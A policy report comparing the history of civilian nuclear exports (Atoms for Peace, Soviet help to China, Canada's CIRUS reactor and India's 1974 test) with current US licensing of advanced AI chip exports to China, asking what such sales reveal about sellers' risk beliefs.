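# What civilian nuclear exports teach about exporting frontier computing power

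## The question, and the basics of reactors, bombs and AI chips

Civilian nuclear exports are the reactors, fuel, training and processing plants that one country supplies to another for electricity, medicine and research. The trade began in the 1950s. Reactors are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and sellers knew from early on that some of their exports could bring a buyer closer to a bomb. Advanced AI chips are also dual-use. Since 2022 the US government has required licences to export the most powerful ones to China, because the Chinese military could use them as readily as Chinese businesses.

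In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes only (*Agreement on the Canada-India Colombo Plan Atomic Reactor Project*, 1956). The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from that reactor (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, according to congressional figures in a Reuters story (*US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

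Both sellers must have seen some danger in what they sold. Canada asked for a promise of peaceful use, which would be pointless for something with no other use, and the American licensing rules exclude military users. But these decisions don't show how serious each seller thought the danger was. Each may have thought it small, or thought it serious and wanted the money or the friendship more. The difference matters for AI, because anyone who argues that governments cannot really fear the technology, since they let companies sell the chips for it, assumes that a government would not allow sales of something it feared. Nuclear exports offer some seventy years of cases on which to check that assumption.

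### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose nuclei split when neutrons strike them. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Getting enough of either is the main obstacle to building a bomb, according to *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group.

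About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. The other 993 are uranium-238, which is slightly heavier and cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is slow and expensive because the two kinds of atom behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by their small difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges. Most power reactors run on uranium that is 3.5 to 5 percent uranium-235. Specialists call uranium highly enriched at 20 percent or more and regard it as usable in weapons, though bomb-makers prefer 90 percent or more.

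Reactor fuel is much closer to a bomb than it looks from those percentages. If a plant starts with the same 1,000 atoms and, for simplicity, loses none of the 7 useful ones, it reaches 4 percent by removing 825 of the 993 unwanted atoms, which leaves 7 useful atoms among 175. To reach 90 percent, it must remove about 167 more. Most of the sorting is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station, and operators can reconfigure a plant built for reactor fuel to do the rest.

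Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor, when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns, over some days, into plutonium-239. The used fuel contains plutonium mixed with leftover uranium and intensely radioactive waste. Reprocessing means dissolving that fuel and separating the plutonium chemically. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, this separation is easier than enriching uranium, though the radiation forces operators to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

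Any uranium-fuelled reactor makes some plutonium. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water to slow their neutrons are particularly good at making the kind that weapon designers want, which is more than 93 percent plutonium-239. Plutonium from fuel that has spent years in a power reactor is only around 76 percent plutonium-239. Defenders of nuclear exports have often said that this mixture has little military use because it may set off a bomb too early. The Union of Concerned Scientists disagrees, arguing that even a bomb that fizzled could explode with the force of about 1,000 tons of TNT, and that an advanced weapons state could design around the problem.

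The main kinds of nuclear export therefore shorten the path by different amounts.

| Export | Civilian use | What it adds towards a bomb | What the buyer still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reactor | Experiments, medical isotopes | Some plutonium in the used fuel; in some designs, highly enriched fuel | A reprocessing plant, unless the fuel is itself highly enriched |
| Power reactor | Electricity | Plutonium in bulk in the used fuel; fresh fuel that is already partly enriched | A reprocessing or enrichment plant |
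| Training | Staff for reactors and laboratories | People who can handle fuel, radiation and plutonium chemistry | Material and plants |
| Enrichment plant | Reactor fuel | The means to make weapons-grade uranium | A weapon design and the skill to build it |
| Reprocessing plant | Recycling of used fuel | Separated plutonium | A supply of used fuel, and a weapon design |

Enrichment and reprocessing plants, together called fuel-cycle plants, are the exports that bring a buyer closest to a bomb. The risk from power reactors is disputed. A large reactor of the common type makes about 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, a large amount by military standards, but the plutonium is in used fuel that the buyer may be unable to process. In a review of *Atomic Assistance* by Fuhrmann (2012), a study of peaceful nuclear aid, Henry Sokolski criticized officials for assuming a clear line between making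 electricity and making weapons.

### Inspectors, a treaty and an American law

When Canada signed its agreement with India, there was no international inspectorate and no treaty against nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States had tried secrecy, banning all nuclear exports under its Atomic Energy Act of 1946, even to Britain, its wartime partner in building the bomb. By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had nuclear weapons. *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew, 2020) explains that the Eisenhower administration concluded that withholding the technology was unlikely to work and might deprive Washington of its chance to manage the growth of nuclear energy. In 1954 Congress allowed exports to countries that promised not to use them for weapons.

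The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it could, that the help it gave or supervised served no military purpose. The second job grew into safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to detect diversion, which is the use of an export for a purpose that its terms forbid. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, count fuel, and install cameras and seals.

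The IAEA uses a "significant quantity" to decide how much missing material should cause alarm. This is the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The agency's glossary sets it at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. By that measure, one large power reactor produces about 25 bombs' worth of plutonium a year. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 sites. Its inspectors can raise an alarm, but they cannot physically stop a government from taking the material.

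The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, turned these practices into a bargain. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, publishes the full text as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could join as nuclear-weapon states, which promise not to help anyone else acquire the bomb. All other members promise not to acquire it and accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, and the nuclear-weapon states undertake to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

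Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material involved, but those able to help with peaceful programmes have undertaken to do so. The treaty's article on peaceful nuclear energy does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and governments have long argued over whether the right to peaceful energy includes them. A member may also withdraw on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, so in principle a state could import a civilian industry under the treaty, learn to run it, and leave. Members made the treaty permanent in 1995, but their five-yearly reviews have since become difficult. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the May 2026 conference broke down over Iran, as those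 of 2015 and 2022 had over other regional disputes.

Before the United States can send a country reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel, the two governments must also conclude a 123 agreement, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. The original 1954 terms required the buyer to keep the agreed security standards, make no military use of the material, and pass nothing on without authority. Congress tightened these terms in 1978, partly in response to India's nuclear test. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer from the Congressional Research Service, lists nine conditions for non-nuclear-weapon states, including IAEA safeguards on all the buyer's nuclear activities, American consent before the buyer enriches or reprocesses supplied material, and an American right to demand everything back after a nuclear test. The conditions do not require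 a buyer to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, though some experts want to add that requirement, which they call the "Gold Standard".

American law requires the seller to put in writing something close to what it believes about the risk. The president must state in writing that the agreement poses no "unreasonable risk" to American security, and the State Department must supply a proliferation assessment, with a secret annex that it prepares in consultation with the head of US intelligence. Because the officials who write the assessment serve the administration that wants the agreement, a reassuring assessment is weaker evidence than a worried one.

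### What an AI chip is

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, while the main chip in an ordinary computer handles a varied list of instructions, a few at a time. AI chips mostly descend from graphics processors, which draw video games by doing the same small calculation for millions of points at once. The Nvidia H200, one of the chips the US government has agreed to license for export to China, does roughly a million billion multiplications and additions a second.

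US regulators rate these chips mainly on two figures. Total processing performance combines the number of operations per second with the precision of each. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip can fetch the numbers it works on, which matters because the arithmetic units sit idle until those numbers arrive. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set limits on both in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For the chips it made eligible for China, the limits are 21,000 for total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth. The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second.

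Training a strong AI model takes many chips. A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions. In training, the developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of words. Meta reported that training the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, took about 31 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H200. One chip would have needed about 3,500 years. Meta used more than 16,000 together, and developers have since built far larger clusters. The chips must exchange results constantly, so they sit in the same data centre, joined by fast links. Running a finished model also takes chips, so a country's stock affects both how strong a model it can train and how many copies it can run.

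A few companies supply AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and AMD is its main American rival. Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei leads in China. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all the advanced American designs using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and the memory comes mostly from South Korea. Users don't need to possess the hardware, because they can use chips in another place over a network. This is called remote access, and it is why the Bureau of Industry and Security asks Chinese buyers to screen whoever might log in.

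### Four explanations of a risky sale

Suppose, crudely, that a government weighs a sale as a careful merchant would. Let *G* be what it gains. Let *d* be its risk belief, its own estimate of how much the sale raises the chance of serious harm, and let *C* be what that harm would cost the seller. It sells when

*G* > *d* × *C*

If the gain is 10 and the harm is 1,000, a government sells as long as it thinks the sale adds less than one percentage point to the chance of harm. Governments do not really calculate like this, and the ministry that wants the contract is seldom the one that worries about warheads. But the inequality helps distinguish the beliefs that could lead governments to sign the same deal.

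The seller may have thought the risk was small, so that *d* was close to zero. It might have judged that the buyer lacked engineers, had no plant for extracting plutonium, or intended to keep its promises.

Or it knew the risk and sold anyway because *G* was large. Selling a reactor brings in money and can make the buyer depend on the seller for fuel and repairs for decades. A government may also want an ally, an oil supplier or a vote at the United Nations more than it wants to keep a technology scarce.

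A seller might also rate the chance of harm high and the cost to itself low. A new nuclear power frightens its neighbours first, and a distant supplier may not feel very threatened. If the neighbours are the supplier's enemies, the supplier might even welcome the result, which makes *C* negative. Few governments would say this publicly, so evidence has to come mainly from archives and from what the seller did.

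The remaining possibility is that the seller thought the sale would make harm less likely, so that *d* itself was negative. If a buyer would get the technology anyway, it may be safer for it to come from a supplier who insists on inspections. Brennan (2025), in *Regaining U.S. Nuclear Energy Dominance*, applies this reasoning to the present market, arguing that as Russia and China win reactor contracts, Washington has less influence over other states' decisions about weapons. Nephew sets out the objections. Looser American rules in the past did not keep buyers from diverting American help to weapons. Russia and China may not be much laxer than the United States, and some analysts think that buyers care far more about financing than about suppliers' non-proliferation policies. Fuhrmann argues that peaceful nuclear aid has itself caused insecurity.

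A seller that only wanted the money would give the same justification. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler announced the H200 rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), where he said that sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In that statement he named a benefit but did not say how much danger his department saw.

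To look beyond official statements, this report asks four questions about each case. What did the seller know at the time, from its own intelligence, its scientists and the buyer's behaviour? What did it gain, in money, influence or alliance? What conditions did it set, and did it drop any of them to win the contract? A seller that trusted inspections should have been ready to lose the sale over them. What happened afterwards? Later events need careful interpretation, because a buyer's bomb does not prove that the seller foresaw it, and a peaceful outcome may have been luck. Approval also does not guarantee delivery. By 18 November 2026 Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, after selling 2.4 billion dollars' worth in a single quarter, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*.

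## The American and Soviet reactor programmes of the 1950s and 1960s

The United States was the first country to offer reactors to most of the world, and its own experts had already explained why that was dangerous. In January 1946 the State Department appointed a committee to study how governments might control atomic energy. Its members at first hoped that inspections could provide security, but they grew more doubtful as they learned more. That March they published *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led the panel of advisers. The report concluded that "the facts preclude any reasonable reliance upon inspection as the primary safeguard" as long as nations ran their own atomic industries. It argued that rival states would always suspect each other of cheating, and that inspectors alone could not police the resulting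 race. The committee wanted an international body to take over the dangerous parts of the work.

The Truman administration took a version of this plan to the United Nations in June 1946. The Soviet Union rejected it, since the Americans would have kept their bombs until the new body was working. That August Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which banned nuclear exports, and the government tried to buy up the world's uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, officials gave up this policy in 1953 and 1954 largely because the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer reactors. They expected Moscow to win a great propaganda victory in poorer countries if Washington had nothing to offer.

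### A bank for uranium

On 8 December 1953 President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the means of making nuclear weapons would eventually spread to other countries, "possibly all others". In the speech, later known as "Atoms for Peace", he proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium to a new international agency, which would guard it and issue it for medicine, farming and electricity.

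Eisenhower had a military reason for proposing an international bank of nuclear material. The United States had far more bomb material than the Soviet Union, so it could easily match large Soviet contributions. *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces the plan to a fear that Moscow would soon have enough bombs to destroy the hundred largest American cities. Soviet contributions to the bank would postpone that day. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which was in charge of American bombs and reactors, warned Eisenhower that hydrogen bombs would undo the plan because they need much less material for the same explosive power.

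The international uranium bank never did what Eisenhower wanted. Moscow offered 50 kilograms of material in 1955, and Washington later offered 5,000. By 1960 uranium was so plentiful that few countries needed the bank to get it. The promise of help with reactors survived, however, and Washington acted on it without waiting for the agency. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in August 1954, and by February 1957 American diplomats had negotiated 43 agreements with other governments.

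### What the Americans sent

Strauss listed the first deliveries at a February 1955 meeting of the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy (National Security Council 1955). The United States had sold heavy water to India and was giving interested countries 200 linear feet of books of declassified research. Some 300 foreign students were about to start courses in America. In August, scientists from around the world met in Geneva for a conference on peaceful atomic energy, where governments competed to reveal the most. The French went furthest, publishing what they knew about extracting plutonium from used fuel.

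Five years later the totals were much larger. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* reports that by October 1960 the United States had 41 agreements in force with 39 countries. It also reports that about 2,500 foreigners had trained in the United States in nuclear science and technology, that another 4,700 had visited its laboratories and plants, and that the country had promised grants of $350,000 each for 22 research reactors. The number of grants reached 26 by 1962, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The NRC’s International Assistance Program From the Atomic Energy Commission to Today*.

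By 1960 the United States had shipped abroad about 20,100 kilograms of uranium, of which 825 were uranium-235. The average enrichment was therefore about 4 percent, close to that of power-station fuel, but some small batches were richer. Early agreements limited research-reactor fuel to 20 percent enrichment. Scientists wanted more, because highly enriched fuel allows a small core with an intense supply of neutrons, and the United States relaxed the limit. From July 1960 an agreement with Euratom, Western Europe's atomic energy community, allowed transfers of highly enriched fuel for research. Fuel enriched to 90 percent or more then became common in exported research reactors.

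In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general counted about 17,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the United States had supplied to foreign countries. By the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb, that was enough for several hundred bombs. Most of it went to Western Europe, Canada and Japan, however, and reactors burned up some of it. A buyer that seized such fuel before use would need only a chemical laboratory to turn it back into metal.

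### What officials knew

On 27 April 1954 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, handed the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, a note about Eisenhower's proposal. Most of the note repeated an old Soviet demand for a ban on using nuclear weapons. But Molotov also pointed out that a reactor that makes electricity on an industrial scale makes bomb material as a by-product, so the programme would increase the world's supply of that material, which it was supposed to reduce.

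Dulles answered on 1 May. According to the State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, he argued that some peaceful uses involved no weapons-grade material and that ways could be devised to guard against diversion from power reactors. No such methods existed yet, and the Soviet government raised the point twice more that year. In August 1955 experts from six countries met in Geneva to discuss how inspectors might detect diversion. By then the United States had begun signing agreements with buyers.

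In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the American experts, told a State Department official that without effective international controls even India, once it had some plutonium, "would go into the weapons business". Other officials estimated that any fairly industrialised country could learn from published papers how to build a plant that separated 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, for about half a million dollars. The reactor to supply it would cost another 10 to 15 million. By the IAEA's later measure of 8 kilograms per bomb, such a country could make two bombs a year. The officials thought this possibility "not remote" for the Netherlands, Israel, Argentina and many others.

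The American government's formal policy was NSC 5507/2, which Eisenhower approved in March 1955. It aimed to keep the American lead in peaceful atomic energy, spread the technology among friendly countries, hold the "free world" together, forestall the Soviets, secure foreign uranium and prevent diversion. Buyers would "ordinarily" send used fuel to American plants for processing, which would have kept them from obtaining plutonium. According to the Arms Control Association's history, however, officials did not enforce their rules strictly.

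The State Department and Atomic Energy Commission's *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957) acknowledged that the United States had not yet inspected anything under its agreements, though it had not yet sent much enriched uranium to any one country either. The report also noted that the policy's aim of preventing diversion covered only the material that America supplied. It suggested that plutonium made in the buyers' own reactors was now an equally important problem, if not a bigger one. Molotov had raised the same objection nearly three years earlier.

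Witnesses at congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that no procedure could prevent all diversion, and that the new IAEA would probably detect a theft only after it had happened. Inspectors might be unable to account for about 2 percent of used reactor fuel. For a large modern reactor, that would be about 4 kilograms of plutonium a year, or half a bomb's worth.

### Why they went ahead

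American officials therefore knew how a civilian programme could lead to a bomb. It is harder to tell how likely they thought this was. The minutes of the February 1955 council meeting are useful evidence because the participants were speaking in private.

Dulles said that the United States had been promising this gift to humanity for over a year, and that it would be in a very serious position if the offer proved "a dud and a bluff". He dreaded what would happen if the Soviets got ahead. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, recalled that the speech had transformed attitudes to America there. Eisenhower wanted to move quickly with Turkey, a strong ally short of electricity. But Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, disliked the cost, and he and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, feared that foreign scientists would learn American secrets. Robert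 Cutler, the president's security adviser, thought it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap power to countries that could not run the plants.

In the recorded discussion of that item, nobody asked whether a buyer might use its reactor to make a bomb. This suggests that proliferation was not a point of debate when they weighed the programme. They may still have seen some risk, since the policy they approved a month later included safeguards.

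Commercial motives also mattered, though less in the 1950s than later. The American industry wanted to establish itself abroad while it was still ahead of Canadian and European rivals. Washington subsidised enriched fuel, which suited American reactor designs and which few other countries could make. Officials believed the subsidy was good for safety as well as business, because a country that depended on American fuel would have to accept American conditions.

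When governments negotiated the IAEA's founding rules in 1956, the American representative, James Wadsworth, proposed that countries receiving power reactors through the agency should hand over their used fuel for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected. The talks stalled, and the US government told Wadsworth to give way.

*Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* offers three reasons for the retreat. Eisenhower did not want to lose the agency. He also doubted that nuclear power would become profitable within a decade, which seemed to leave plenty of time to deal with plutonium. Above all, his government worried much more about the Soviet arsenal than about new nuclear states. Dulles told Congress in 1956 that the programme's chief attraction was that it would help stop the Soviets from building a stockpile big enough for "a completely devastating attack".

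The third reason is convincing, though Dulles told different audiences different things. In 1954 he had assured Molotov that the agency was not a measure for controlling weapons. The second reason does not fit Eisenhower's words very well. At the 1955 meeting he argued with some impatience that coal cost $62 a ton in Paris, so atomic power might already pay in some places. If he meant it, he had reason to expect the plutonium fairly soon. His commission's experts, however, correctly expected a long wait, and by 1960 most of the big foreign projects had fallen behind schedule.

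In terms of the earlier inequality, the officials gave the gain, *G*, a high value because they were competing with Moscow for influence in the rest of the world. They knew that the chance of harm, *d*, was above zero, but they expected the harm to come late, and they feared a different kind of harm more. Each of these judgements made them more willing to sell reactors.

### The case for the programme

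Weiss (2003), reviewing the programme after fifty years in *Atoms for Peace*, concluded that it had accelerated proliferation. In the Arms Control Association's history, this conclusion is correct but incomplete. India, Pakistan and Israel used American help for military ends, but the same programme produced the IAEA, safeguards and the expectation that states should not acquire the bomb. These later helped other governments detect and stop military projects in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea.

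There is good evidence that inspections grew out of the exports. The draft of the IAEA's rules that eight Western-aligned governments circulated in August 1955 provided for inspection only in broad terms and did not list it among the agency's functions. American officials strengthened the inspection provisions over the following months, as a condition of supplying the agency with uranium. By 1960 American safeguards applied to 62 facilities in 23 countries, without incident. To show that inspection was no insult, the United States also offered to open four of its own reactors to the IAEA. But the rules then before the agency's board covered only reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, and left out large power reactors and reprocessing plants, where most of the plutonium would be.

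The defence also depends on what would have happened without American exports. A later memorandum for the council, quoted in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, gave the official view that the United States had "more to gain than lose" by joining in its friends' nuclear plans, because it could then restrain them. That makes sense if buyers would have found another seller. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union was hardly competing. The 1957 progress report described Soviet offers outside the communist bloc as limited to isotopes and training, except in Yugoslavia and Egypt. Defenders can answer that Soviet offers were thin because the Americans had reached buyers first, and that Canada, Britain and France were also ready to sell. Neither side can prove what would have happened, but the Soviet threat that Dulles dreaded in 1955 was mostly a prediction.

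### Soviet help for China

The Soviet Union also knew that reactors produce plutonium that can be used in weapons, since Molotov had explained this to Dulles. It still began giving away reactors, and in 1955 it promised research reactors and training to its allies in Eastern Europe and to China.

Soviet help to China soon went much further. In October 1957 the Soviet government signed a secret agreement to help China make nuclear weapons, and promised to supply a sample atomic bomb with technical drawings. Soviet engineers helped to design and equip an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in the north-west. This help was deliberate, not a side effect of civilian trade. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had narrowly survived an attempt to remove him that June, and he wanted the support of Mao Zedong, who led the largest communist country.

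The alliance then deteriorated. Mao spoke calmly about a nuclear war that might kill half of humanity, and in August 1958 his forces shelled islands held by Taiwan, which risked drawing the Soviet Union into a war with the United States. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet Union wrote to China that it would not send the sample bomb, citing its talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1960 it called its engineers home. But it had already supplied much of what China most needed, the plant at Lanzhou for making bomb material. Chinese engineers finished the plant, and China exploded its first bomb, made with Lanzhou uranium, on 16 October 1964.

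Moscow set stricter terms for its later power-reactor exports. It supplied fuel to its Eastern European allies and took it back after use, so buyers did not need to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel and could not stockpile plutonium. Finland bought two Soviet reactors for its Loviisa power station around 1970 and sent their used fuel to the Soviet Union, and then Russia, until 1996.

Moscow's experience with China seems to explain less of its later demand for used fuel than the order of events suggests. In 1960, a year after the refusal, American officials heard that the Soviets would offer India a large power reactor with "no strings attached", meaning no safeguards, and the Soviet bloc was still opposing the IAEA's inspection system. The Soviets had also opposed Wadsworth's plan for the agency to hold used fuel, though they later demanded such fuel for themselves. In 1957, before the quarrel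 with China, American officials had already noticed Moscow trying to tie its allies' atomic programmes to its own, and taking back their used fuel would have served that aim whether or not Moscow feared their bombs.

Research reactors were a further exception. Egypt, Iraq and North Korea all received Soviet ones in the 1960s, and buyers of research fuel generally kept it after use. Moscow had probably become more wary of powerful allies, since it never again gave one that kind of help. The evidence that it had come to fear civilian reactors is much weaker. Moscow also gave up little by requiring buyers to return used fuel. Brennan finds that taking it back makes Russian reactors especially attractive to buyers today, because they don't have to store the waste.

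### Getting the uranium back

In 1978, four years after India's nuclear test, the US Energy Department started a programme to convert research reactors to uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. A reactor core needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235 whatever the enrichment, so replacing 93 percent fuel with fuel just under 20 percent meant fitting almost five times as much uranium into the same space. Engineers developed a denser fuel from a compound of uranium and silicon, which American regulators approved in 1988. The Soviet Union made a smaller change, cutting the enrichment of the research fuel it exported from about 80 percent to 36 percent.

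In 1992 Congress barred exports of highly enriched uranium for research reactors unless the buyer agreed to convert to low-enriched fuel once a suitable type existed. By the early 2020s about 70 reactors worldwide had converted, and others had closed.

Recovering the uranium already abroad took longer. The United States accepted used research fuel from its customers until 1988, let the arrangement lapse, and revived it only in 1996. When the Energy Department's inspector general examined the revived programme in 2004, it covered about 5,200 of the 17,500 kilograms. He expected the programme to recover about half of that, and found no effort to recover the other 12,300 kilograms.

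Governments worked faster after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they began to worry about terrorists stealing the fuel. In August 2002 a joint operation flew 48 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about two bombs, from the Vinča institute near Belgrade to Russia. The uranium was fuel for a Soviet-built research reactor, and the US government needed a private charity to pay part of the cost of the operation. Russia has since taken back more than 2,000 kilograms of Soviet and Russian uranium. By the early 2020s American programmes had removed, or confirmed the disposal of, more than 7,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium in 48 countries and Taiwan.

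## Canada's reactor for India and the 1974 test

India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada supplied. The reactor ran on natural uranium, which India could mine at home, so India did not need highly enriched uranium from another country. Indian engineers extracted the plutonium that formed in the fuel. Under the April 1956 agreement, described in Nonproarchive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India provided the site, at Trombay near Bombay, along with labour and local materials. Canada paid for design, manufacture and supervision, and trained the staff. The United States sold the heavy water, so the reactor became known as CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor, United States.

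CIRUS was a large research reactor, producing 40 megawatts of heat, and its design suited plutonium production. Its heavy water absorbed very few neutrons, which left plenty to turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Operators could also remove the fuel after months rather than years, before much of the plutonium-239 had absorbed further neutrons. A power company would avoid this because it wastes fuel, but that mattered less for CIRUS because it didn't generate electricity.

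A reactor of this kind makes a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat it produces. At full power all year, CIRUS would have made at most about 14 kilograms. In 1968 Canadian experts estimated up to 12 kilograms a year, enough for one and a half bombs by the IAEA's measure.

### Why Canada accepted a promise

Canada supplied the reactor under the Colombo Plan, which provided economic aid to Commonwealth countries in Asia. According to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster*, a campaigners' report, Canadian aid covered $9.5 million of the reactor's cost of about $17 million. *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022), a history of India's nuclear programme, adds a commercial motive. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, the state company that developed Canadian reactors, wanted a foothold in India, which had the most advanced nuclear programme in the developing world. The company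 got one in 1963, when India agreed to buy a 200-megawatt power reactor for Rajasthan, modelled on a Canadian plant that was not yet finished.

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy department, firmly opposed inspections. During the negotiations over the IAEA's founding rules, he complained that safeguards would create "an infinite chain of control" over countries that needed help, while countries that needed none would escape them. The 1956 agreement with Canada contained a promise of peaceful use but no right to inspect.

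Canada tried to add controls later, when India needed fuel. The Canadian high commissioner set out the terms in a secret letter of February 1960 to Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister. That April a Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed the letter to American officials, and the State Department's *Safeguards* (1960) records the conversation. Under the letter's terms, Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements. India would keep the records and inspect itself, and if Canada asked for an audit, the two governments would write the report together. The audit would cover only plutonium from the Canadian fuel. The high commissioner admitted in the letter that this plutonium could not be identified, since the reactor would also burn Indian fuel. India could choose to offer Canada an equivalent amount of plutonium at a fair price.

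The American official told Williamson that this meant Canada had no safeguards. Williamson said, off the record, that he completely disagreed with the terms. Lorne Gray, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had negotiated the original deal directly with Bhabha, and Canada's foreign ministry had learned of it only afterwards. By the time safeguards came up, Canada was so deeply involved that it had to accept whatever safeguards it could get. Williamson called back three days later with a further reason, saying that if Canada had refused, India would have finished the reactor alone and filled it with Indian fuel. The Canadians were afraid that the reactor would then fail and damage their reputation.

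This is unusually direct evidence about a seller's reasoning. Canada's representative at the IAEA was fighting for strong safeguards at the time, so the Canadian government did not think reactors were harmless. But supporters of the sale had made the deal before those who worried about bombs saw it. By the time the diplomats could object, Canada was more afraid that the reactor would not work than that it would help India build a bomb.

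It is hard to know whether Canada could have got better terms in 1956. Bhabha had asked Britain for help with a smaller heavy-water reactor in 1954, and the British were not eager, so India may not have had another supplier.

The Americans also had less right to complain than their official suggested. They sold India 21 tons of heavy water for CIRUS under a contract in which India promised only to use it for research into, and the use of, atomic energy "for peaceful purposes". An American legal paper of 1972 dates this contract to March 1956, but two documents from 1970 that quote it give 16 March 1960. If the later date is right, the United States had accepted a bare promise for the same reactor six weeks before it criticised Canada for doing so.

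### India's plutonium plant

India needed a reprocessing plant to use the plutonium. Bhabha bought the engineering designs in 1959 from Vitro International, an American company whose parent had helped build plutonium plants for the US government. Sarkar notes that the sale was legal and caused little concern, since the United States had declassified much of the technology in the 1950s. Indian engineers built the plant themselves at Trombay, so no foreign government had a right to inspect it.

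Bhabha's civilian explanation for the plant was the three-stage plan he had set out in 1958. Ordinary reactors would make plutonium, a second generation would burn it, and a third would run on thorium, which India has in abundance. But the later reactors were many years away. In May 1964 Hughes, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, examined the plant in *Indian Nuclear Weapons Development* (Hughes, 1964). He found that India's power programme did not need it yet, that no other country without nuclear weapons had one of its own, and that it had cost only about $7.5 million. He had also seen a report that India was changing the CIRUS fuel every six months, which was unusually often for research but suited to making weapons-grade plutonium.

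Hughes had no evidence of work on a weapon and thought India had probably not decided to build one. But he suspected that it had deliberately taken the first step, having plutonium available on demand and free of inspection. Australia's envoy, Plimsoll, reported in *Savingram from Plimsoll to Department of External Affairs* that R. K. Nehru, a senior Indian diplomat, later told him that the plant's main significance was its availability for military use, and that the late prime minister had known this when he approved it.

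Some Americans were less worried by an Indian bomb than by a Chinese one. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's director of policy planning, proposed that the United States help India test a nuclear device before China did. He thought an Indian bomb would reduce the prestige of a Chinese one, so for him the *C* in the earlier inequality might be negative. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, rejected the idea. China's victory over India in a border war in 1962 and its first nuclear test in 1964 then gave Indians a strong military reason to want a bomb.

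### The warnings

In June 1968 Canadian inspectors visited CIRUS and were alarmed by the figures they saw. Some of the fuel had spent so little time in the reactor that its plutonium was weapons-grade, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022), which draws on declassified American telegrams. The inspectors could do little about it.

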